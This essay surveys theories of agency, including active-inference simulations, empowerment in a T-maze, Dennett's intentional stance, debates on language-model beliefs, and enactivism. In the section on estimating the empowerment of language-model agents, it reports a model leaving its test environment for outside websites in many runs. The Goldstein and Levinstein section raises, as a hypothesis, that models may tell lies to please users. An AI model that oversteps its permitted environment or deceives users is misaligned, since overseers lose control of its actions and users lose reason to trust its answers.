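For the simulated version of Pong, Friston and colleagues replaced the neurons with a program. The box measured five units by six, and the program received 30 pixels, each on or off. Its model had a loop of 40 hidden states and a second factor that could change in three ways, but it did not specify how any state would appear in the pixels. The loop suited the game because a ball bouncing diagonally in a box of that size repeats its path every 40 steps. After a miss, all the pixels became random.

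The program missed the ball for the first 150 steps or so. Over 512 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, it learned that some states produced unpredictable pixels. These states score badly on the ambiguity term of expected free energy, so the program avoided them by hitting the ball. The experimenters hadn't given it the aim of hitting anything, and what looks like a goal emerged from a general aversion to unpredictable input. This aversion produced good play only because the experimenters had arranged for misses to be unpredictable.

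The program did worse in a box eight units wide and four high. It looked only one step ahead, and the paddle was often too far away by the time a miss was imminent. Friston and colleagues then specified hitting the ball as the intended state and added backward planning.

| Task | Without an intended state | With an intended state |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, 5 × 6 box | Rallies of up to 7 hits | Not tested |
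| Pong, 8 × 4 box | Rallies of up to 4 hits | Rallies of 4 to 6 after about a minute, fluent play by about three minutes |
| Tower of Hanoi, 100 problems | Solved only those needing 4 moves or fewer | Solved all 100 |

The Pong comparison changes two things at once, because the improved program has both a goal and a new way of planning. The goal also came from outside the program, and Friston and colleagues compare supplying it to telling a child what is expected of her.

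The Tower of Hanoi test is a cleaner comparison. In this version, the player rearranges four balls on three towers, which allows 360 arrangements, to match a target within twelve moves. Both programs were given the target, one as a preferred outcome and the other as an intended state, and both evaluated only their next move. The program without backward planning could make progress only when the arrangements on the way looked increasingly like the target. The program with it could plan up to 64 moves deep within milliseconds. This is good evidence that backward planning solves long puzzles, but it can't be evidence that backward planning amounts to intending, because the definition of intending already assumes that it does.

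In the remaining test, a program explored a maze for 256 steps and then travelled to a target square. With a mild aversion to black squares, it took a short cut across one, but with a strong aversion it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided them all. Its preferences limited how it pursued its intention, much as a person who intends to get to work on time may still be unwilling to drive on the pavement.

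Friston and colleagues also claim to have shown that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. However, their simulations do not include a reinforcement learner, and some reinforcement learners simulate possible futures before acting. A program rewarded for receiving predictable input might also learn to play Pong as a result. A better argument is that nobody knows how to reward a dish of neurons, but this concerns what experimenters can do and does not establish what happens in the dish.

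The preprint of *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* suggests that the living cultures may have shown sentient but not intentional behaviour, since they never played as fluently as the program with a goal. This inference is weak, because a culture could also play badly because it lacked fine control over the paddle. The journal version, published in *Neural Computation* in 2025, is worded more cautiously. Its abstract describes cultures that "modulated activity to improve gameplay", whereas the preprint described them as spontaneously learning to play.

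A later use of inductive planning widens the gap between this technical sense of intention and the ordinary one. The program in *From pixels to planning* controls a paddle and starts from the belief that the next event will lie on a path to a preferred one. Like the fish in the previous section, it predicts a future that its own movements then bring about. It has no explicit representation of action and, unlike Davidson's woman at the light switch, no belief about what its actions achieve.

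### Three criteria and the parts of a model

Wilson and colleagues, who include Friston, start from Davidson and require three things of an agent. They match each to part of a POMDP.

The first is intentionality in their sense, which is based on the same pairing of beliefs and desires as in the heating controller. Posteriors serve as beliefs and preferred distributions as desires. The model represents them separately, so an agent can believe it is in one situation while preferring observations that belong to another.

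Rationality, the second requirement, means that an agent's decisions follow from its understanding of the world. The agent meets this requirement by choosing the course of action with the lowest expected free energy. Wilson and colleagues regard this as guaranteed, and attribute any strange behavior to the agent's beliefs, preferences or assumptions about the world, never to how it decides. But every agent of this design would then meet the requirement, so it cannot be used to distinguish among them.

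Explainability requires that an observer can trace an action back to the states that caused it. In a POMDP, the observer can see how the beliefs changed, how each option scored and why one was chosen. This bears directly on Davidson's "because". The requirement also makes agency depend partly on the observer's tools, since a large neural network might fail it only because nobody has yet worked out how to interpret the network.

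### Empowerment

To measure how much agency a system has, Wilson and colleagues use empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Polani is also one of Wilson's co-authors. Empowerment is the channel capacity between a system's actions and its later observations, or the most information that its choice of action could carry about what it will observe next:

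Empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(O) − H(O|A)]

H(O) is the uncertainty about the next observation before one knows the action, and H(O|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Their difference is the mutual information between action and observation. It depends on how often the system takes each action, so the definition uses the probability distribution over actions, p(a), that maximizes it.

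A person at a working light switch has one bit of empowerment over the light, because two actions lead to two distinguishable results. If the bulb has blown, she has none. In general, if a system can reliably bring about k distinguishable observations, its empowerment is log₂ k bits.

### The T-maze, step by step

The simulated animal starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The animal can go left, go right or go down to a cue, where an arrow points to the cheese. If it enters either arm, it is trapped there and keeps getting the same observation whatever it does. The animal has two moves and plans only one step ahead.

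At the start, going left gives cheese or a shock with equal probability, and so does going right. The two actions therefore count as one. Going to the cue shows an arrow pointing left or right, again with equal probability. The best mixture visits the cue half the time and an arm the other half, which makes all four observations equally likely, so H(O) is two bits. Once one knows the action, two equally likely observations remain, so H(O|A) is one bit. The difference is one bit. (If the animal chose each of the three actions a third of the time, the difference would be only 0.92 bits, which is why the definition takes the maximum.)

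In a trap, every action leads to the same observation. There is no uncertainty for the action to reduce, and empowerment is zero.

If the animal instead visits the cue and sees an arrow pointing right, then going right will bring cheese, going left will bring a shock, and staying at the cue will show the same arrow again. Each of the three actions leads with certainty to a different observation, so empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

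| Position | H(O) | H(O given A) | Empowerment | Wilson and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| In an arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low or zero agency |
| At the cue | 1.585 bits | 0 | 1.585 bits | High agency |

An animal that minimises expected free energy goes to the cue, where there is an arrow but no cheese, because the arrow gives it one bit of information about the maze. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment, so a designer need not add empowerment as a separate aim.

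The rise in empowerment depends on whose knowledge one uses to calculate it. If the cheese is already on the right, someone who knew this could predict the result of each action from the start, and would calculate an empowerment of 1.585 bits before the animal had moved. Visiting the cue changes what the animal knows without changing the effect of any action. Wilson and colleagues distinguish subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs, from objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment really works. They say that the two coincide in their maze, but this is true only if one treats the position of the cheese as random rather than already fixed.

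### What the score measures

All three labels in the last column apply to the same animal. If it does everything right, its agency rises from intermediate to high when it visits the cue, then falls to zero when it eats the cheese. Wilson and colleagues suggest that only physical constraints work on agents with zero empowerment, while highly empowered agents need social norms or changes to their preferences. Taken literally, this means the animal would need a different kind of governance after each move.

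The calculation is correct. Empowerment is a property of a position as well as of a system, and in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), agents can use it to seek the position where it is highest. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that the best mixture of actions is used to score a state and does not predict what anyone will do. An animal that had the same model of the maze but chose its moves by tossing a coin would therefore also score 1.585 bits at the cue. The score doesn't measure whether the animal wants anything or decides sensibly, both of which the three criteria cover.

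Wilson and colleagues also consider "actual empowerment", a version that takes preferences into account. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves only one real option. By this measure, the cheese-loving animal always has zero empowerment, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. This is a difficulty for them, since an animal with a clear aim and the means to achieve it gets the lowest possible score. They reply that actual empowerment is too narrow for their general claim about exploration, although it remains useful for describing particular agents. They would prefer to measure what an agent can really do, given its errors and its goals, but they have no workable definition of that.

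The result also depends on how one divides the observations. In the T-maze that comes with pymdp, a standard software package for active inference, the animal observes its position, its reward and the context separately, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Left and right look different because the animal can see where it is, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step and the cue doesn't increase it. Wilson and colleagues point this out and explain that they designed a smaller maze partly for this reason.

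Their remedy is to count only the observations that the agent has preferences about, here the reward. This works in an idealised version of the maze. At the start, both arms give cheese or a shock at random and the cue gives neither, so empowerment is one bit. After the cue, the animal can choose between cheese, a shock and nothing, which again gives 1.585 bits. But this requires knowing what the agent prefers before measuring its agency.

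Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show why a restriction of this kind matters. They prove that a system can have unlimited empowerment over things that make no difference to any goal it might have. Even in random simulated environments designed to avoid this problem, empowerment and measures that take goals into account agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### Measuring a system whose model nobody knows

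Wilson and colleagues take the idea of phenotyping from computational psychiatry, where researchers build models that mimic a patient's behaviour and then ask which settings explain the symptoms. In the T-maze simulation, they instead built the animal, chose its beliefs and preferences, and calculated what followed. This shows that the criteria can be stated precisely, but not that anyone could find out whether an unfamiliar system meets them.

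Anyone using empowerment to measure a machine's agency would first have to define what counts as an action, what counts as an observation and how far ahead to look. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses empowerment to compare the energy efficiency of machines, and insists that such comparisons are meaningful only when these conventions are explicit. Otherwise, a machine's measured agency could rise simply because someone recorded its surroundings in more detail.

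Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a system's influence without knowing its model, using records of what language models did and what happened next. They train one network to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one, and another to score the same fit when it is also given the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action matters. This is closer to actual than to potential empowerment, because it uses the actions the system really takes. In simple grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, their estimates ranked states in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

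On websites, empowerment scores generally rose with success at the assigned tasks, but there were exceptions. One model, Qwen, scored well while failing its tasks on a copy of Reddit, where it left the test environment for outside websites in 40 per cent of its runs. In a simulated shop, smaller models scored higher than a larger one because they invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. Song and colleagues conclude that empowerment measures what a system does to its environment, not whether its actions help with the task.

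Beliefs and preferences are harder to recover. Wilson and colleagues mention two kinds of animal that would both run straight into an arm of the maze. One has an unusual preference for seeing the same thing repeatedly, and the other has a faulty belief about the cue because it reasoned badly. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by showing both the arrow before they move. If the animal that reasoned badly wants cheese and can read the arrow, it should now go to the arm the arrow indicates. The animal that likes repetition should be equally happy in either arm.

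A fitted model would therefore have to predict behaviour in situations that were not used to fit it, and do so better than simpler explanations. Explainability also requires an intervention. If an internal state is supposed to be the belief that the cheese is on the right, then changing only that state should send the animal left.

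## The intentional stance: agency as what best predicts behaviour

The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For example, someone who models an unfamiliar animal's beliefs and preferences has to check the model by predicting what the animal will do next. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires consists in nothing more than being predictable in this way. Someone can use the stance without knowing what goes on inside the system or deciding whether it feels anything.

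### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting a system, and all of them can be tried on a chess computer.

Taking the physical stance means finding out what the machine is made of and using the laws of physics to calculate what its circuits will do. This works in principle for anything, but the calculation would take far longer than the game. Taking the design stance means ignoring the materials and assuming that the machine will do what its makers designed it to do. Anyone can predict that the "new game" button will reset the board, and someone with the program and enough patience could work out the next move by following the instructions by hand. These predictions fail when the machine breaks.

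Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer treats it as a player that knows the position and wants to win. In Dennett's example, the computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook.

To take this stance, one treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. One then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

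Dennett says a system ought to believe every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief then needs a special explanation, such as a hallucination or a lie. He credits people with a standard list of basic desires, including desires for food, comfort and survival, and a bizarre or harmful desire also needs a special explanation. One starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and lowers the estimate if it falls short.

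The resulting predictions are rough, but good for someone who has never seen the program. Dennett later estimated that in chess the stance usually lets a predictor rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves, leaving only a few.

Dennett argues that if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, that system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) summarises a rule of parsimony from Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987): we should take the stance only if it gives us predictive power that we could not feasibly get otherwise, and should ascribe beliefs no more detailed than the predictions require. A thermostat, for example, cannot tell rooms and boilers from anything else, so it believes at most that something is too something, not that the room is too cold.

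### Why a lectern is not a believer

The strategy seems to work on everything, a problem Dennett illustrates with the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern were rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would stay put, and it does. Shoham's cooperative light switch raises the same problem.

Dennett answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit, so the stance didn't improve our predictions. With people, animals and chess computers, it often lets us make predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

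This answer seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street by tracking particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, so if belief depended on the observer, we would have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

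Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a real regularity, which is that countless other movements, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact, even if nobody takes it.

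He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human who overhear one side of a telephone call. Mrs Gardner learns that someone is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating many other things, including that the car will slow at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no concept of intention.

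### When a pattern is real

The Martians miss a pattern, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes a pattern real. It starts with pictures that each have ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, so each picture shows five black bars. A computer then adds random noise, which gives some dots the wrong colour.

Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a shorter message might state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin called a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett borrows this definition and counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

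The saving depends on the noise. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, an ideal code for the exceptions takes on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits.

Suppose that stating the rule for the bars takes another 50 bits.

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions | Bits in total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
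| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | None |

When half the dots are wrong, the rule wastes 50 bits. Dennett includes a picture like this and says readers will have to take his word that the same program produced it. He thinks we should hesitate to say that the bars are still there.

We can often ignore the exceptions to a pattern and accept some mistakes. In a picture with 25 per cent noise, someone who bets that every dot follows the bars will be right three times in four, using only the 50-bit rule. How much error is tolerable depends on how serious the mistakes are and how much effort a better description would take. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that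 one of them is wrong about which pattern is there. Similarly, two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to one person and predict her equally well, and there might be no further fact about which of them is right.

Dennett's next example, which is closer to a machine, is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. A single rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on. Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one can use these to build a general-purpose computer that runs a chess program. One could predict this chess player's moves perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or, at some risk of error, by recognising it as a chess player and working out White's best move.

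Everything in this world is visible, and one simple rule governs all of it. If the chess-playing pattern is real even there, we cannot dismiss a computer's apparent goals merely because the computer follows rules.

### Fiction, pattern or fact

People who agree that the stance works can still disagree about what its success tells us about a machine.

Dennett sometimes encouraged the view that beliefs are a useful fiction. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a passage from *The Intentional Stance* in which Dennett describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". If that is right, the stance's success in predicting a machine's behaviour shows that it is convenient to talk about the machine as if it were an agent, but not whether it is one.

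In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defends mild realism about beliefs. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points but still useful in physics. On this view, the stance's success shows that the machine's behaviour contains a regularity that a purely physical description would miss. The regularity may be strong or faint, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a machine has beliefs. Jerry Fodor also required a matching pattern of sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett replies that a system can follow a good rule without containing a statement of it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

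Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. It supports the strongest conclusion, because a machine that passes this test has beliefs, and there is no further question about whether it *really* has them. John Searle's distinction between real and merely as-if intentionality would then not correspond to any difference. Dennett's claim about true believers commits him both to interpretationism and to the existence of real patterns. But one can accept that the patterns are real and still hold that belief requires something more.

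Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, count behaviour as "well explained" when the explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and is easy to use. The explanation that an apple falls because it desires to reach the ground is easy to use, but it predicts little, because we cannot tell when the apple has the desire except by watching it fall. By contrast, a person's desire for coffee lets us predict that she will buy a cup, will not want another after drinking several, and may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to make these everyday predictions.

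### Reading a free energy model from the stance

A follower of Dennett can treat the beliefs and preferences in a free energy model as a precise vocabulary for the intentional stance. But being able to describe a system this way is not evidence of agency, since even a lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is. The description counts as evidence only if it predicts the system's behaviour better than a mechanical description does, or equally well and more briefly.

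For the heating controller, this comparison can go either way. Over a single hour, the model needs five numbers, while the rule "heat if the sensor fires" makes the same predictions with none, so attributing beliefs to the controller doesn't improve the predictions. Unlike Beni and Friston's criterion, a test based only on behaviour also cannot distinguish the calculating controller from the bare wire.

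Suppose instead that the controller carries its estimate forward from hour to hour. After twelve hours it could have received any of 4,096 (2¹²) sequences of readings, and a table of its responses would need a line for each. The model needs only its original numbers and a couple more for how often people come and go. We could also use the model, but not the table, to predict what the controller will do if the owner becomes more tolerant of complaints.

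An engineer could object that the controller's program is just as short, because it is the same calculation. The free energy model would then be a design-stance description with the word "belief" added. This objection is fair for the simulated animal in the T-maze, because its designers wrote the model that drives it.

Intentional vocabulary is more likely to prove useful where there is no program to read. Kagan and colleagues used the free energy principle to predict what would make neurons improve at Pong, and by Dennett's standard the prediction's success counts in favour of the free energy description. It would count for much less if a simpler account that did not mention beliefs made the same prediction.

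### Do language models have beliefs?

Lederman and Mahowald use a puzzle about names to apply interpretationism to language models. They first defend a rival idea, based on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that such models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no thoughts about him. They argue that even new sentences from a language model can get their meaning in a similar way, from the human writing the model was trained on.

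New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and give true facts about that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text had used it for him. They also discuss a model that draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they did not exist before.

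On a standard theory of reference, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If the language model has no intentions, they must come from someone else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- People who rated the model's answers during training may have supplied the intention, but models without this training plausibly produce new names too.
- The developers may have intended the model's words to refer, but one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences.
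- The user may have intended it, but a random text generator could happen to produce the same prompt.
- Readers may supply the meaning, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising reply. The difficulty is to avoid also giving meaning to words that the wind happens to trace in sand.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument relies on the judgement that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, and they have some sympathy with people who deny this.

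Lederman and Mahowald doubt that language models are conscious or sentient, but they are explicit that their argument does not concern consciousness. Interpretationists attribute beliefs to people on the basis of behaviour, not consciousness, so they can attribute beliefs to a language model on the same basis.

Frankish also takes the stance towards chatbots but reaches a different verdict about what they want. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a fan should go to see the town. The answers all fitted together, and Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted them without crediting ChatGPT with a belief about the wedding. (In another trial it said Paris.)

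Someone taking the intentional stance also assigns a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Frankish argues that a language model has no needs, because it does not have to keep itself alive or reproduce. He therefore credits it with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player produces replies that are cooperative by human standards. In his view, a chatbot does not inform, advise or warn anyone. He calls it "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that it has many beliefs and almost no desires.

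Lederman and Mahowald explain the new name by attributing to the model an intention to refer to Robespierre, whereas Frankish holds that the model is only making a move in a game. Both accounts would predict much the same text. If only prediction counts, these interpreters may be in the position of Jones and Brown, with no fact that settles which of them is right. But it matters a good deal to users whether a chatbot is trying to inform them.

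### Representations without settled goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) split the question into whether language models contain representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They published an expanded version under the same title in the 2026 volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the internal activity directly and check whether the model's moves change to match.

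Interpretationists cannot base their case on such findings, because they hold that beliefs and desires depend on what a system does. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to that case. A small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal.

They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied answers, and some of the inconsistent ones are lies. But if we can explain away every inconsistent answer as a lie, the beliefs we ascribe no longer predict anything, as in the lectern example.

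The published article adds a passage on coding agents, which are language models that write and test software over many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow its current plan. They also give reasons for doubt: the user sets the goal, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training may have left it with a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of coherent desires.

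For a strict follower of Dennett, only the patchwork of competing tendencies should matter much, because it would make predictions fail. An employee's behaviour is just as predictable when the goal comes from a manager, and an agent that lasts for one session can be predictable throughout it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open how well the predictions hold up, and only tests of real agents can settle that.

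### When we cannot do without the stance

The philosopher Christian List turns Dennett's definition into a test for when to attribute agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), he proposes that free will requires intentional agency, a choice between alternative possibilities and control over the resulting action. He argues that we should attribute these to a system if we have good explanatory reasons to, especially if we cannot adequately explain its behaviour without them.

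List treats the intentional stance's success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Unlike interpretationism, his view allows that the stance could succeed with a system that is not an agent.

List's test is also stricter. A chess computer is one of Dennett's standard examples of an intentional system, but List would not credit it with free will, because we can describe it without mentioning choices, as a device that follows a fixed rule from each board position to the next. The same goes for a thermostat. In a footnote, however, List concedes that if we have to mention the program's goals to state the rule, we have not eliminated those goals from the description. For a strong chess program, the alternative might be an impossibly long list of positions.

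List keeps consciousness out of his definition of free will on principle. We can establish from the outside whether a system makes choices and controls its actions, whereas consciousness concerns what things are like for the system itself. A being could in principle have either without the other. He prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions, so that we can develop a theory of free will without first having a theory of experience.

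### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the same year as *True Believers*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that behaviour cannot be enough. Suppose programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour, and the machine stores them all. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but it would only be looking up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

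Nobody could build this machine. If the questioner makes one remark a minute in an hour-long conversation and has 100 sensible options each time, the table has to cover 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, different sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The size of the table matters to Dennett because he thinks his criterion constrains what a believer can be like inside. In *True Believers* he imagines improving a simple thermostat, whose mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank. He gives it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer cold from being in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its inner workings could do, until it is hard to interpret its internal states as being about anything except heating that room. In practice, then, anything that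 behaves flexibly enough to be a believer will have a complex inner organisation that fits its surroundings.

Block can accept all of this. Interpretationism is a claim about what belief is, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. Dennett's more radical reply to such cases is to deny that we can coherently conceive of them. He holds that anything that behaved in every respect like a thinking, conscious person would be one. But Block's machine only has to imitate a person in typed conversation for an hour, so this reply does not clearly cover it.

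Lederman and Mahowald discuss the easier case of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked from simple scripts. They treat it as a lookup table and argue that even if it fooled someone for an hour, the lookup explanation would still be better than one in terms of beliefs, because it predicts ELIZA's mistakes. Block's machine makes no mistakes during the hour, and its table is far too long for anyone to use. "It will say what a sensible person would say" is a far shorter description, so the pattern is real by the standard of *Real Patterns*.

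A strict interpretationist therefore seems committed to saying that the machine has beliefs, at least for the hour its table covers. One could instead attribute the beliefs to the programmers, who used their judgement to fill the table, but then the system's history matters as well as its behaviour. List's version of the view handles the case better, because it treats the conversation as evidence of agency and the discovery of the table as stronger evidence against it. But this response requires an explanation of what the table lacks, which Dennett's criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

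## The view that only self-maintaining systems act

Enactivists hold that only systems that keep themselves in existence are agents. On this view, Block's conversation machine is not an agent because nothing it prints affects whether it continues to exist. An enactivist can accept that a machine behaves exactly like an agent, or that a free energy model fits it perfectly, and still deny that it acts.

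### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words like "goal" and "action" without explaining them. The definitions do agree that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they draw three conditions for agency, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

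Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because it makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

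Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity, which is harder to define than it sounds. Energy is a poor guide, because a gliding bird is acting although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do little better. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the terms of the interaction. In slightly simplified notation, they write

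dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E), Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each influences the other. In the third, the agent also changes p, one of the conditions under which they interact, for a limited time. The diver's muscles change the condition from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. This is awkward because they wanted a definition that did not depend on an observer.

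Normativity means that the system has norms of its own, which it can fail to meet. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a bacterium can fail to find food. If it keeps failing, the chemical reactions that make up its body will stop. Enactivists call this dependence on continued activity precariousness. Because of it, some conditions are good or bad for the bacterium whatever anyone else thinks of them.

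| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Meets its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues then define the kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and keeps at least one other going, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

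Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes the tremor without relying on what the patient feels, because the movement follows no norm of the patient's own. Kagan and colleagues' doubts about blindsight, by contrast, rested partly on patients' reports. Barandiaran and colleagues also object to AI research that aims for consciousness or real emotion while taking for granted that there is already an agent to have them. Reflexes are harder for them to classify, because a reflex can protect an animal even though its mechanism works independently of the rest of the body, and they leave the question open.

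The heating controller fails the test because warming the house doesn't help keep the controller's circuits running, and the owner chooses the acceptable rate of complaints. The simulated animal in the T-maze fails too, because its designers gave it its preference for cheese. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as even a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside.

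### What makes something matter to a machine

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, apply this approach to an old difficulty in AI. Anything a system knows might be relevant to what it should do next, but it can't search through everything it knows before each step. They think living things largely avoid this difficulty because they have needs. A hungry animal sees food as something that matters, without first registering a neutral object and then working out its relevance. They define the problem of meaning as how to build an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals.

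According to Kiverstein and colleagues, a state gets its meaning from the system's history and structure, which determine what the system needs. Information alone does not give a state meaning, since the rings of a tree correlate with its age but mean nothing to the tree.

Engineers have found it hard to build machines that produce and repair their own bodies. Di Paolo therefore suggested in 2003 that they build robots that acquire habits. A habit can sustain itself much as a cell does, because the organisation of nerves, muscles and surroundings it depends on lasts only if the person keeps performing it. Such a habit need not be good for the body, as smoking shows. A robot with such habits would have something to maintain, and could judge situations by whether they helped maintain it.

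A system does not have these stakes just because a free energy model fits it. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam will fall into step, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that choose actions by expected free energy, and suggest that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could serve as the system's own norm.

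Kiverstein and colleagues use the example of a simulated bacterium built by Tschantz and colleagues. It either swims forward or tumbles, which changes its direction. It tumbles when it expects a worse result from swimming on, learns what tumbling does, and swims forward again once it expects a better result from that. Changes in its free energy act as feedback about how well it is doing. Kiverstein and colleagues also sketch how nested Markov blankets might represent a self-maintaining network, in which each process's activity keeps another's inputs within the range it needs, but they leave the mathematics to future work.

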